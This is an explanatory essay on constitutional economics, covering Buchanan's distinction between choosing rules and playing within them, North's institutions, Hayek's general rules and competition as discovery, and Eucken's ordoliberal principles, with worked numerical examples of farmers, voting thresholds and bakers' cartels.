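# The rules of the game and play within them in constitutional economics

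## What it means to separate the rules from the play

Constitutional economics, also known as constitutional political economy, is the branch of economics that studies the rules people live under: how different rules work, where they come from, and whether a group could choose better ones. "Constitution" here covers the founding document of a state, but also property law, the charter of a club and the customs of a trade. The American economist James M. Buchanan (1919–2013), who won the Nobel Prize in 1986, did most to found the field. Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, quotes in full Buchanan's 1990 definition, which describes a research programme on the "working properties of rules and institutions" and on how they are chosen or come into being.

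Most economics starts after the rules are set. A shopper has a budget and faces prices, a firm has costs and faces a tax code, and the economist asks what each will do. Buchanan (2004), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, distinguished these choices within constraints from choices among constraints. Having fewer options rarely makes anyone better off, but Buchanan argues that people accept limits on themselves mainly in exchange for having the same limits put on others, much as they might give up apples for oranges.

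The idea is older than the name. In 1776, Adam Smith treated political economy as a branch of the "science of a legislator", and Buchanan saw his work as a revival of Smith's. In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that reformers should change the rules by which politicians decide, and should judge a change by whether nearly everyone would consent to it. *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy and Law and Economics* (Van den Hauwe, 1999) traces Wicksell's influence.

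### Poker, traffic and markets

Buchanan liked to explain the distinction between rules and play with poker. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) contrast the choice between stud and draw poker, which the players must make before the first hand, with one player's choice during a game of stud to fold or stay in for another card. The players choosing a game consider which will be better to play, while the player deciding whether to fold considers what will win. Everyday speech blurs this distinction because "game" can mean either a sport, such as basketball, or a single match.

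Frank Knight, who taught Buchanan at Chicago, thought that games, like all social life, mix shared and opposed interests. As Vanberg recounts, every player has an interest in the game itself, and so in people generally obeying its rules. Each player also wants to win, and so has a reason to cheat. When the players discuss the rules, each also has a reason to push for the version that favours their own way of playing.

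The analogy with parlour games is limited. People design these games to make play enjoyable, and the players all share the aim of winning. Drivers want to get to different places, and good and bad drivers have to share the road. Brennan and Buchanan therefore use traffic as their second example. Rules of the road let drivers pursue their separate purposes without colliding, largely because each can predict what the others will do. Drivers can make these predictions only if the rules last. If a coin toss decided the side of the road each morning, there would in effect be no rule. Some rules also need far less policing than others. Once everyone drives on the right, a driver seldom gains by driving on the left. Rules against theft need more policing because a thief does best when everybody else is honest.

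Markets have rules, though they can be so familiar that we overlook them. Two bakers who compete on price and quality do so under rules about who owns the flour, what counts as a sale, and what happens to a baker who burns down the other's shop. Under different rules, the same people with the same skills and motives would produce different results. Brennan and Buchanan mention fishing, where trade may work well, with supply meeting demand, while nobody owns the fishing grounds and so no boat has a reason to leave fish for next year. More skilful trading cannot fix that. Their remedy for any such common resource is a rule that gives someone ownership of it and the means to enforce that ownership.

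What counts as a rule depends on whose choice is under discussion. A landowner who burns a pile of brush acts within the law of property. A legislature that bans brush burning changes the landowner's rules, but it also acts within a rule, such as the rule that a simple majority decides. People can therefore compete over the rules as well as under them. A baker can spend money on a better oven, or on lobbying for a licensing law that keeps a third bakery out of town. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, the economic historian Douglass North (1992) wrote that economists rightly praise competition for driving efficient markets, but that the same force drives people to arrange the economy in their own favour at others' expense. Someone who is losing in the market can turn to politics, and will weigh the cost of doing so against what a better bargain under the existing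 rules would bring.

### Institutions and organisations

North studied rules because he wanted to explain why some economies had grown rich when most, for most of history, had not. In *Institutions*, North (1991) defines institutions as the "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". They include formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. In his 1992 essay, he also counts enforcement as part of the institution. On that view, a ban on theft backed by a working court is a different institution from an identically worded ban with no court.

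Banks and universities are institutions in ordinary English, but North calls them organisations. Organisations are players in the game, groups of people with a common purpose, such as firms, trade unions, political parties and schools. North separated the rules from the players to study how each affects the other. The rules determine which organisations form and what their members choose to learn. If piracy pays best, North observes, people will organise to become better pirates, and if raising output pays best, firms will invest in that instead. Organisations can also shape the rules. North (1994) says in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance Through Time*, that people create formal rules to serve whoever has the bargaining power to make them, and that efficient rules are only one possible result. He mostly studied how people ended up with the rules they had, while Buchanan mostly asked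 which rules everyone could accept.

Economists' accounts of competition rely mainly on three institutions: property rights, contracts and the rule of law. North divides a property right into the rights to use a thing, to receive the income from it and to transfer it to someone else. A contract is an agreement, made binding by the rules, in which at least one side promises to do something later. The rule of law means that general rules, known in advance, apply equally to everyone, including the officials who enforce them.

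There is a practical reason for the generality in that last definition. In *Of the transference of property by consent*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a society should assign possessions by rules such as who already holds the thing, which are more general and leave less room for doubt than judging who is best suited to have it. He admitted that this often leaves things with the wrong people, and his remedy was to let owners trade. As for binding officials, a property right that holds against the neighbours is of little use to an investor if the ruler can ignore it. North points out that a capital market will not develop where a ruler can seize assets at will.

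Economists also classify rivalry by the sum of the gains and losses of everyone it affects. Rivalry is positive-sum if that total is above zero, zero-sum if gains and losses cancel, and negative-sum if losses are larger. Poker for money is zero-sum, which is another way it is a poor model of a market. Two bakers competing for the same order are in a zero-sum contest for that order, and one may go out of business. But their customers get cheaper and better bread, and the total normally rises when those gains are included. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, therefore described the market as a game that enlarges the pool to be shared when people play by the rules, but leaves each player's share largely to chance. Armed robbery is negative-sum because the loot only changes hands, while money is spent on weapons and locks.

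### Two farmers and a fine

This example shows how a rule can improve on destructive rivalry. Two farmers each grow 10 sacks of grain. Either can spend 3 sacks on weapons, and an armed farmer can seize 5 sacks from an unarmed neighbour. If both arm, neither can take anything. Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is the farmer's final holding and the second is the neighbour's.

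| | Neighbour stays unarmed | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer stays unarmed** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **Farmer arms** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If the farmer expects the neighbour to stay unarmed, arming yields 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 sacks, compared with 10 for staying unarmed. If the farmer expects the neighbour to arm, arming yields 7 and staying unarmed yields 5. The farmer therefore arms either way. The neighbour reasons identically, and both finish with 7 when they could have had 10. Together they hold 20 sacks in peace, 17 after a one-sided raid and 14 when both arm. The total shrinks because each armed farmer spends 3 sacks on weapons, while a raid only moves grain from one barn to the other.

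This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making the selfish choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both refrained. Brennan and Buchanan use the same structure to explain why societies need rules at all. They note that the players need not be equals. Multiplying one farmer's numbers by a hundred would change nothing, because only the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes matters. They also note that agreement alone doesn't solve the problem. If the farmers agree to keep the peace, a farmer who trusts the neighbour to do so can still gain 2 sacks by breaking the pact. Breaking it is not irrational given these payoffs, so we need to explain why a farmer would keep it.

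If a court fines any farmer who arms for a raid, each farmer has to weigh the expected fine, which is the size of the fine times the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 6 sacks with an even chance of getting caught is an expected fine of 3. Arming against an unarmed neighbour now yields 12 minus the expected fine, compared with 10 for peace. Arming against an armed neighbour yields 7 minus the expected fine, compared with 5 for staying unarmed. In both cases, staying unarmed is better if the expected fine is above 2. The threshold is the same because weapons cost 3 sacks and are worth 5 to their owner in both cases, either as loot taken or as loss avoided. In general, to deter arming, the expected fine has to exceed what a raider can seize minus what it costs to arm.

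The effect of the fine depends on what it punishes. If the court punished only completed raids, a farmer who expected the neighbour to arm would still do better by arming, getting 7 instead of 5, since two armed farmers don't raid each other. Such a rule would make peace possible, but it would also allow a standoff sustained only by mutual suspicion.

If running the court takes 1 sack a year from each farmer, each keeps 9, compared with 7 without it. They would be better off with the court as long as it took less than 3 sacks from each. In Buchanan's terms, they have made an exchange: each gives up the chance to raid a peaceful neighbour, worth 2 sacks, and escapes the risk of being raided, which would mean losing 5. But the bargain depends on the court keeping to its own rules. An official who can fine the farmers can also rob them, and one who took 4 sacks from each instead of 1 would leave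 them with 6, less than they had when they were armed against each other.

### Why peace is not enough

Secure possession lets each farmer keep what one farm can grow, but both could do better by specialising. Suppose one has good soil for grain and the other has good pasture for sheep. If each concentrates on one product and they trade, each ends up with the equivalent of 14 sacks, which leaves 13 if the court still costs them 1 sack each.

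The rule against raiding is not enough to get them the larger sum. The grain comes in at the end of summer and the wool in spring, so the grain farmer has to deliver first and wait. By spring the neighbour already has the grain, and does better by keeping the wool too. This isn't a raid, because the grain farmer handed over the grain willingly. A grain farmer who sees this coming won't specialise, so both stay at 10, or 9 after paying for the court, and lose 4 sacks each. They need a second rule, that people keep their promises.

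In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume describes two farmers in much the same position. One has corn that is ripe today, the other has corn that will be ripe tomorrow, and each could use the other's help with the harvest. Neither feels any kindness for the other or expects any gratitude, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Hume thought three conventions built on one another: stable possession, transfer by consent, and promises. Transfer by consent is not enough by itself, because people can hand over only particular things that are present, not ten bushels in general or next week's labour.

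Hume relied on reputation, not a court, to enforce promises. Someone who says "I promise" accepts the penalty of "never being trusted again" after a failure, and Hume believed that even a little experience of society would teach people to value that trust. This may well be enough for two neighbours who need each other every harvest, and it might keep them from raiding each other too. The table above describes a single encounter, so it makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they often are between people who will meet again. According to North, self-interested people usually find cooperation worthwhile when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the other has behaved before, and are few in number. Without those conditions, cooperation is hard to sustain, and effective institutions have to raise the benefits of cooperating or the costs of defecting, as the fine does for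 the two farmers.

People now ask the same question about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little direct supervision, including by trading and making contracts. The farmers' two rules work because a farmer has grain that a court can take and a name that the neighbours will remember. An AI agent may own nothing, and whoever runs it may be able to copy it or restart it under another name. So it is not obvious who should pay when an agent breaks a rule, or who loses people's trust when it breaks a promise.

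## Buchanan: rules that everyone could agree to

The two farmers accept a court because each expects to keep more grain with it than without it. Buchanan thought that political rules in general are legitimate if the people who live under them agree to them, or at least could have agreed to them. Viktor Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, traces this test to Buchanan's premise that individuals are the only source of value. On that premise, an economist has no separate standard of the common good by which to judge a constitution. In a trade, an onlooker's only evidence that both sides gained is that both agreed. Buchanan saw politics as exchange too, so he applied the same test there. Vanberg points out that exchange was an ideal for politics, and that Buchanan did not claim governments usually meet it.

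Buchanan developed the idea in two stages. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock took people's property rights as given and asked what voting rules they would choose. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he asked how people could come to agree on property rights in the first place.

### The price of being outvoted

Suppose the members of a town have to decide how many of them must agree before the town can act. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the *Calculus*, Buchanan and Tullock have each member weigh two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses a member expects from other people's decisions. Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

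External costs are highest when any one person can make decisions for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that repairs any street at a resident's request and charges all taxpayers for the work. Each resident gets the whole benefit of the repair but pays only a small share of the cost, so the town spends far too much on streets. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity because anyone can veto a decision that would harm them.

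Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise as more members must agree. When a proposal needs only some members' support, its backers can replace anyone who asks too much. Under unanimity they can't, so each member can hold out for the whole gain, and Buchanan and Tullock expect agreement in a large group to become almost impossible. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they observe that a town that cared only about these costs would do best with a dictator.

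Their curves have no numbers, but made-up numbers can show how the choice works. Suppose k is the share of members who must agree, external costs are 100(1 − k)², and decision-making costs are 50k².

| Share who must agree (k) | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total | Total if external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 2/3 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
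| 0.8 | 4 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Moving towards unanimity is worthwhile as long as it cuts external costs faster than it raises decision-making costs. At share k, external costs fall at a rate of 200(1 − k) and decision-making costs rise at a rate of 100k. The two rates are equal when k is two thirds, so that is the best share to require. If external costs double, they fall at a rate of 400(1 − k), and the best share rises to four fifths.

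With formulas of this shape, a simple majority is best only if both costs carry the same weight, which would be a coincidence. Buchanan and Tullock similarly concluded from their curves that there is nothing special about the halfway point, and little difference between requiring 51 per cent and 49.

Members would want a rule close to unanimity for decisions that threaten their property, because losing such a vote can be ruinous. In Buchanan and Tullock's example of zoning, a town may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a plot. Being outvoted on matters such as fire safety or mosquito control does less harm, so a looser rule is enough. The group may also do better to leave a matter to private choice. If doing so costs each member 35, collective action costs less under a two-thirds rule, at 33.3, but not under simple majority or unanimity.

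### Unanimity for the rules but not for each decision

A member who accepts the two-thirds rule expects to lose some votes, but the rule is still worth accepting because its cost over the whole run of decisions is 33.3, compared with 50 for unanimity. If the same is true for every member, all of them can agree to the rule. Buchanan and Tullock therefore kept unanimity as the standard for choosing rules, while expecting people to choose a less demanding rule for daily decisions. A group that votes on its voting rule needs another rule for that vote, and so on without end, so they admitted that they were simply assuming unanimity for the choice of rules.

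Unanimity matters to Buchanan and Tullock because they see agreement as the only test of whether a change benefits everyone. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they apply this test to a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. Suppose the smoke does 100 of damage and a filter costs 60. If the neighbours pay the factory 80 to fit one, each side gains 20 and both will vote for it. If no payment could win everyone's agreement, even when bargaining costs nothing, they conclude that the harm was only apparent.

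Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg explain in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021) that Buchanan wanted the winners from a change to actually compensate the losers, whereas many economists would be content to show that they could. An outsider can only guess what would make someone better off, and the test of that guess is whether the person agrees to the change.

A whole society can rarely agree on ordinary policies, but agreement is more likely on general, lasting rules. In Brennan and Buchanan's example, a dairy farmer opposes a cut in milk price supports because the loss is plain. The same farmer might support a lasting rule against all political interference with prices, because it is much harder to tell whether the savings on everything the farm buys will outweigh the lost support. Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty. People who can't tell how such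 a rule will affect them have little reason to push for a version that favours their own side, and good reason to look for one they could accept wherever they end up.

The idea resembles the veil of ignorance of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know who they were. Buchanan's veil is thinner, because people behind it know who they are but not how a rule will affect them over the years. Munger and Georg Vanberg note that Buchanan therefore thought people making real constitutional choices could be in nearly this position, especially when they expect the rules to last.

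The veil of uncertainty fails when people can predict which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting classes, religions or ethnic groups, one of which is already dominant. Members of that group can predict that they will keep winning, so they have no selfish reason to grant the others an equal say. This excludes many real societies. Even without such a split, uncertainty makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee it. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a discussion of *The Reason of Rules*, leaves open whether uncertainty is enough to save the unanimity test.

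### From anarchy to a contract

The *Calculus* takes property as settled and relies on uncertainty to put people on an equal footing. Buchanan did neither in *Constitutional Contract*, the chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* that starts from a world without law. He wanted to know whether selfish and unequal people could have signed a contract like the one he describes, though he did not believe that anyone ever had.

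Two people share an island. Each can grow food, guard it, or steal the other's, and each adjusts to what the other does until neither can gain by changing course. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution, a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. Nobody has any rights yet, but each can predict roughly what they will end up with, which gives them a position to bargain from. The two farmers with weapons ended up with 7 sacks each, but in Buchanan's own example A ends up with 10 units and B with 2.

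Like the farmers, both gain from the disarmament contract, in which they agree to cut back on guarding and raiding. In Buchanan's example it brings each party 5 more units, so A has 15 and B has 7, and the gap between them stays at 8.

The natural next step is for each to keep what they grow, but they may not both agree to this. Suppose A can grow 12 units undisturbed and B only 3, while in anarchy B's theft leaves A with 7 and B with 5. B would lose 2 units by respecting A's property. If A first hands over 3 units, they hold 9 and 6, and both do better than in anarchy. Buchanan concluded from self-interest alone, without appealing to fairness, that some redistribution may have to come before property rights. John Locke and others in the natural-law tradition gave special status to people's claim to what they produce, but Buchanan treated it as one possible settlement among several.

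Buchanan accepted that, by the same reasoning, the contract might be something like slavery. If A is strong enough to kill B, or to seize nearly everything B grows, B's prospects in anarchy are so bad that almost any terms improve on them. The weak might then agree to work for the strong, who would let them keep a little more than bare subsistence. Both sides gain compared with open conflict because they spend less on fighting. Buchanan conceded that this was a "somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery" and said he included it to keep the theory fully general.

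The case shows that mutual gain proves little when one party's alternative is terrible, and even less when the other party makes it so. *Exchanges with and without the sword*, a critique of this part of Buchanan's work, argues that he could have added a right of exit, which would separate free exchanges from those made under threat. The disarmament contract, as Buchanan describes it, includes no such right.

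Two people, such as neighbouring farmers, may be able to police their own contract. In a large community, one more thief hardly changes how anyone else behaves, and few people have much reason to punish thefts from others, so the contract has to provide for an enforcer. Buchanan compares the enforcer to an umpire whom two boys appoint after they have divided up their marbles and settled the rules of a game. The umpire has no say in who gets which marbles. Buchanan therefore rejects the common claim that the state defines property rights.

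He called this umpire the protective state. Its only job is to find out whether someone has broken the rules and to apply the penalty set in the contract. The productive state supplies things that people cannot easily buy individually, such as defence, so it has to choose how much to provide and who will pay. It needs a legislature, and the voting rules of the *Calculus* apply to it. Buchanan thought that courts overstep their role when they make law. But he treated the rules for both states as parts of one bargain. Someone who does badly out of the division of property might still agree to the contract if it also promises to fund public services through progressive taxes.

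### Rulers who might be rogues

The umpire could become a robber, like the official in the farmers' court, and Buchanan saw no obvious way to prevent it. People who write a constitution therefore have to decide what to assume about those who will hold power under it. Brennan and Buchanan argue that the right assumption for choosing rules may differ from the right one for predicting behaviour. They compare the problem to hiring a builder. A sensible client picks one with a good reputation, then signs a contract written as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is there in case the trust proves misplaced.

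They add an arithmetical argument about monopolists that applies equally to rulers. Suppose half of all rulers take 10 from the economy for themselves, the other half take nothing, and the damage is the square of what they take. The damage is then 100 under a bad ruler and 0 under a good one, or 50 on average. A constitution-writer who planned for the average ruler, taking 5, would expect damage of only 25. When harm grows faster than misconduct, rules should therefore guard against someone worse than average. But a balanced-budget rule tight enough to stop a spendthrift government also stops one with a good reason to borrow, so how tight the rules should be still depends on how officials actually behave.

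Munger (2026), in an introduction to public choice for Econlib, gives the assumption a mild reading. He describes public choice, the economic study of politics, as holding that people's motives are mixed everywhere. People in markets are often generous, and officials often care about the public. He objects to economists who assume that people are selfish in shops but benevolent in parliaments. If officials behave differently from shopkeepers, he looks for the reason in the rules they work under.

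Even a good voting rule lets a majority take from a minority. Suppose two of three farmers vote to tax the third 3 sacks, and collecting the tax wastes 1. The two split the other 2, so each gains 1 sack while the third loses 3. If the law had to treat all three alike, each would pay 3 sacks, collection would waste 3 of the 9, and each would get 2 back. Everyone would lose 1 sack, so nobody would vote for the tax. A road that costs each farmer 3 sacks and is worth 5 to each would still pass.

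This requirement is the generality principle, the theme of Buchanan and Roger Congleton's *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998). They wanted constitutions to stop majorities from singling out particular groups for benefits or burdens. Such a rule restrains even a selfish majority, because the majority has to bear whatever it imposes. Buchanan and Tullock had noted in 1962 that people can accept looser voting rules when laws are general, since being outvoted then harms them less. In the formula above, if generality cuts the weight on external costs from 100 to 50, the best share falls from two thirds to one half.

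Generality protects people less when their circumstances differ. If only one of the three farmers keeps sheep, a tax on sheep singles out that farmer without naming anyone.

### Did anyone agree?

Hardly anyone has ever agreed to a constitution, an objection Hume raised against social contract theories long before Buchanan. People also don't have to keep a promise they would have made but didn't. In reply, Munger treats hypothetical agreement as a standard for judging coercion and says it does not turn coercion into consent. By this standard, coercion is suspect if nobody could plausibly justify it to the people being coerced. He also endorses the economist Randall Holcombe's warning that taxation does not become an exchange just because the government spends the money on services.

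This position is reasonable, but it gives up a lot. If nobody has actually agreed, someone has to judge what people would have agreed to. Buchanan did not trust outsiders to make that judgement, so he insisted on real payments and real consent.

Another question is whose agreement counts. Members of a club consent by joining, and people who don't like the terms stay out. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) objects that Buchanan and Tullock start instead from a whole political community that must authorise whatever anyone does, so a few willing people can't act together without its approval.

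Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, says that one of the most common and persistent charges against the approach is that it favours existing rules. If a change needs everyone's agreement, one person who does well under the present rules can block it. Munger and Georg Vanberg show that the problem extends to any rule that requires more than a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, three voters out of five are enough to keep things as they are but not to change them.

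Buchanan answered the charge in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. He argued that the existing rules are special only because they exist, and that every reform has to begin from them. He denied that this meant approving of them. He also asked who would have the right to impose a change that others reject, and where that right would come from. Munger and Georg Vanberg similarly argue that critics need a measure of legitimacy that does not depend on agreement, and that they have to say what it is. The demand is fair, but keeping a rule in force also imposes it on people who reject it, so Buchanan's question applies to those who would keep the rule too.

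Buchanan did expect privileged people to give up some of their advantage sometimes. Suppose A has 15 units and B has 7, but B grows stronger, so that a return to anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. A has reason to fear that B will stop respecting the contract, and may accept a split of 13 and 9 to save it. But A accepts less only because B has become dangerous, so people who are both badly treated and weak can expect no such offer. Buchanan conceded that a favoured group in control of the government may see no need to bargain, and that this risks breakdown or revolution.

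He conceded even more about later generations, who have made no promise that honour could oblige them to keep. He asked whether the rules they inherit are close to what they could expect to get by renegotiating today. As the gap widens, more people break the rules. In his invented illustration, violations rise from 0.001 per cent of all behaviour among the founders to 0.01 per cent among their sons, with no change in policing. The community then has to spend more on enforcement or revise the contract. This helps to explain when people will follow inherited rules, but it does not show that heirs have a duty to obey them.

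Buchanan believed that people could deliberately redesign their rules, and criticised Hayek for leaving too much to evolution. But someone has to do the work of revising them, and better rules are a public good, because everyone enjoys them whether or not they helped to bring them about. As Vanberg explains, people can profit from lobbying for a privilege, but self-interest gives them no comparable reason to study, draft and argue for rules that benefit all. Buchanan's answer was an "ethic of constitutional citizenship", a duty to help look after the rules. This answer is awkward for the theory because it requires some people to be morally better than the theory assumes, whereas Brennan and Buchanan had recommended rules as a way to achieve social order without moral improvement.

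## Hayek and the ordoliberals: general rules and a policy to protect competition

Buchanan wanted people to choose their rules together, but Friedrich Hayek thought that nobody had chosen most of the rules on which a market depends. People had followed them for generations, and judges had put them into words while settling disputes. A group of economists and lawyers at the University of Freiburg in Germany shared Hayek's respect for general rules, but they had watched firms use their legal freedoms to stop competing. They wanted the state to protect competition as well as property. Their doctrine later became known as ordoliberalism, from the Latin *ordo*, meaning order.

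### Rules and commands

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) separates the rules of just conduct, which apply to everyone, from the rules by which an organisation pursues its aims. He calls a rule of just conduct a *nomos* and a rule that serves a ruler's purposes a *thesis*. In its summary of these terms, the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016) says that a *nomos* doesn't require anyone to perform a particular action, so people can use knowledge that their rulers don't have.

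Suppose a stream runs past a farm and then drives a mill. In a dry summer, an official could order the farmer to keep the sluice shut on Tuesdays so that the miller can grind. This command names a person, requires an action and serves a purpose the official chose, and it is only as good as the official's knowledge of what the water is worth at the farm and at the mill. A rule might forbid any owner to take more than half the flow of a stream, while letting owners sell their half. It would apply to every stream and every owner, and leave open whether the water should go to crops or to flour.

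If a day's water is worth 4 sacks of grain to the farmer and 6 to the miller, the farmer can sell it to the miller for 5, and the miller grinds. If the farmer then starts growing a crop that needs more water, and the water becomes worth 8 sacks to the farmer, the sales stop. Under the rule, nobody else has to learn these numbers, whereas the official would have to find them out and issue a new order each time they changed.

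Hayek says that nearly all rules of just conduct are prohibitions. The exceptions he mentions include children's duties to their parents and, in English common law, the duty to help people in danger at sea. The rules also don't assign particular things to particular people. Property law, for example, sets out how anyone can come to own a field, but not which farmer owns which field. The rules can't protect people from every harm, either. A customer who changes bakers may hurt the first baker badly, but if bakers had a right to keep their customers, the customers would lose their freedom to choose.

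Hayek tests a rule by asking whether people are willing to apply it in every case it covers and whether it is consistent with the other rules they accept. A rule that fails is unjust, but one that passes may still turn out to be unjust. He compares this with Karl Popper's view of science, in which an experiment can refute a theory but never prove it.

People have to apply such rules even when they dislike the result, because they need rules for the very reason that they can't foresee every result. Hayek points out that people who knew every consequence of every action would need no rules. If a court lifted the limit on the farmer's water whenever the judge thought the crops needed it more, the miller could never plan on having any.

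### What competition finds out

Hayek thought the purpose of competition was to discover things nobody knew beforehand, such as the price of the water before the farmer and the miller bargained over it. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) observes that holding a sporting contest would be absurd if everyone knew in advance who would win.

Hayek objects to the model of perfect competition, which economists often use to describe competition. The model assumes that everyone already knows which goods exist, what they cost to make and what buyers want, so competitors would have nothing left to do. A real baker doesn't know the lowest cost of a loaf until somebody has tried a new oven or a cheaper flour. Much of what people know is also a skill in spotting chances, which they couldn't write down and send to a planning office. People use prices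 to decide where to look for those chances.

This process has to disappoint some people's expectations. If two bakers each expect to supply the whole town, they can't both be right, and losses lead the one who bakes too much to change his plans. Hayek compares this to the feedback that keeps a machine steady. He concludes that market incomes can't always match what others think people deserve, because some prices have to fall through no fault of the sellers.

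Hayek makes modest claims for competition. If nobody blocks it, he expects people to make whatever they can sell at a profit. He also expects the producers to be people who can do it at least as cheaply as anyone who stays out, and their prices to be no higher than an outsider could offer. An all-knowing planner could do better, but Hayek says it is fair to compare competition with methods people can actually use.

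Hayek also admits that nobody can check how well competition works in the cases that matter, because they would already have to know the useful facts it had missed. People can test only whether societies that rely on competition do better, and he thinks the history of civilisation shows that they do. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because those societies differ from others in many ways besides competition.

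Hayek also argues that the rules themselves developed through trial and error. Some people broke with custom and tried something new, such as bartering with outsiders or respecting private plots of land. They didn't need to know why it worked. Groups that adopted the better practices prospered, grew and attracted outsiders, and this spread their rules. On this view, rules can reflect more experience than any one person who follows them has.

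### What went wrong with laissez-faire

The economist Walter Eucken and the jurists Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth founded the Freiburg school in the 1930s. Vanberg (2004), in *The Freiburg School*, says they thought every economy rests on an economic constitution, meaning its rules of the game, including customs as well as laws.

Eucken (2006), in *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, an essay first published in 1949, argues that the failures of the nineteenth century came from confusing these rules with the play. The state had written strict laws on property, contracts, companies and patents, but within those laws it left private parties to fight over the framework of the economy as well as over daily prices. Firms formed cartels, which are agreements among competitors to fix prices or share out markets, and employers and workers organised too. Their standard terms of business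 displaced much of the state's own law. They then used their influence to get trade measures that made them stronger still. Eucken concludes that laissez-faire, the policy of leaving the economy to itself, gradually became a policy of intervention.

Eucken saw three ways of directing an industrial economy. Central planning joined economic power to political power, and he had lived through the results. John Maynard Keynes had suggested relying on self-governing bodies between the individual and the state, but Eucken expected organised industries and professions to fight one another with strikes, lockouts and embargoes. That left competition, which needed a state willing to set it up and maintain it.

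In 1949, Eucken clashed with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises over monopoly at the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of liberal scholars that Hayek had brought together. Mises wanted an "unhampered" market. Vanberg objects that the word means little unless we know which rules the market should have. He uses Hayek's distinction between rules and interference. An order that fixes the price of matches is interference, because it keeps the price from responding to supply and demand. A ban on phosphorus in matches is a rule that applies to every maker and leaves competition intact, and people can judge it by weighing its cost against the illness it prevents. Hayek was closer to Eucken than to Mises on this. Kolev and Horn, who present the first translation of Eucken's talk at the society's founding meeting in 1947, find strong parallels between the talk and Hayek's research at the time.

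### Eucken's principles

Eucken set out eleven principles for a competitive economy. *Walter Eucken's Principles of Economic Policy Today* (van Suntum, Tobias Böhm and colleagues, 2011) explains that competition in this economy would both limit private power and put resources to good use. The seven constitutive principles create such an economy, and the four regulating principles correct it where competition falls short.

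| Principle | Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Working prices | Constitutive | Prices move freely enough to show what is scarce. Eucken judged every other policy by this. |
| Stable money | Constitutive | Money keeps its value, so that a change in one price tells people something about that good. |
| Open markets | Constitutive | Neither the law nor other firms keep newcomers out. |
| Private property | Constitutive | Owners decide how to use land and firms, under pressure from competitors. |
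| Freedom of contract | Constitutive | People choose their partners and terms, but can't use contracts to end competition. |
| Liability | Constitutive | Whoever takes the profits also bears the losses. |
| Steady policy | Constitutive | Governments change the framework seldom enough for people to make long investments. |
| Monopoly control | Regulating | An independent office supervises the monopolies that remain. |
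| Income policy | Regulating | Moderately progressive taxes correct the distribution of income. |
| Full costs | Regulating | Firms take account of damage to others, such as pollution. |
| Unusual supply | Regulating | The state may step in where falling wages make people work more, which pushes wages down further. |

The principles depend on one another. Without competition, private property gives owners power over customers and workers. Freedom of contract lets firms agree to keep newcomers out of a legally open market. If a government covers a firm's losses, its managers can take risks at other people's expense, and the firm may outlast better-run rivals. Money matters because, as Eucken explains, banks create most of it by lending, and it disappears when borrowers repay. A surge in lending can raise prices in general, and a baker then can't tell whether a higher bread price means that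 people want more bread.

The Freiburg school accepted a minimum income for people unable to earn a living but rejected subsidies and other privileges for particular industries. Alfred Müller-Armack, who coined the term "social market economy" for what became West Germany's system, set no such limit on social policy. Vanberg suspects that this helped to erode market principles in Germany over the following half-century.

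### Why three bakers may not agree on a price

Eucken's condition on freedom of contract looks odd at first, because it is not obvious why courts should refuse to enforce a contract that benefits everyone who signs it. Eucken asks why three bakers in a thirteenth-century town should compete when they could agree not to.

Suppose a loaf costs 2 coins to bake, and the town buys 120 loaves minus 20 for every coin of the price. When the bakers compete, the price falls to 2 and they sell 80 loaves. If they agree to charge 4, they sell 40 loaves and share a profit of 80 coins. Their customers lose 80 coins by paying 2 more for each of those 40 loaves, and another 40 by going without 40 loaves that were worth more to them than the old price. All the bakers gain from the agreement, but the customers, who were not party to it, lose more than the bakers gain, so the town as a whole is 40 coins worse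 off.

The bakers have the same problem as the two farmers with weapons. Each earns about 27 coins under the agreement, but a baker who charges slightly less than 4 can sell to the whole town and earn nearly 80. A court that fined the cheat would preserve the agreement, as the farmers' court preserved the peace, but here outsiders gain when the agreement breaks down. German courts did enforce cartel agreements. In 1897 the Reichsgericht, then the country's highest court, upheld a price agreement among wood-pulp makers in Saxony.

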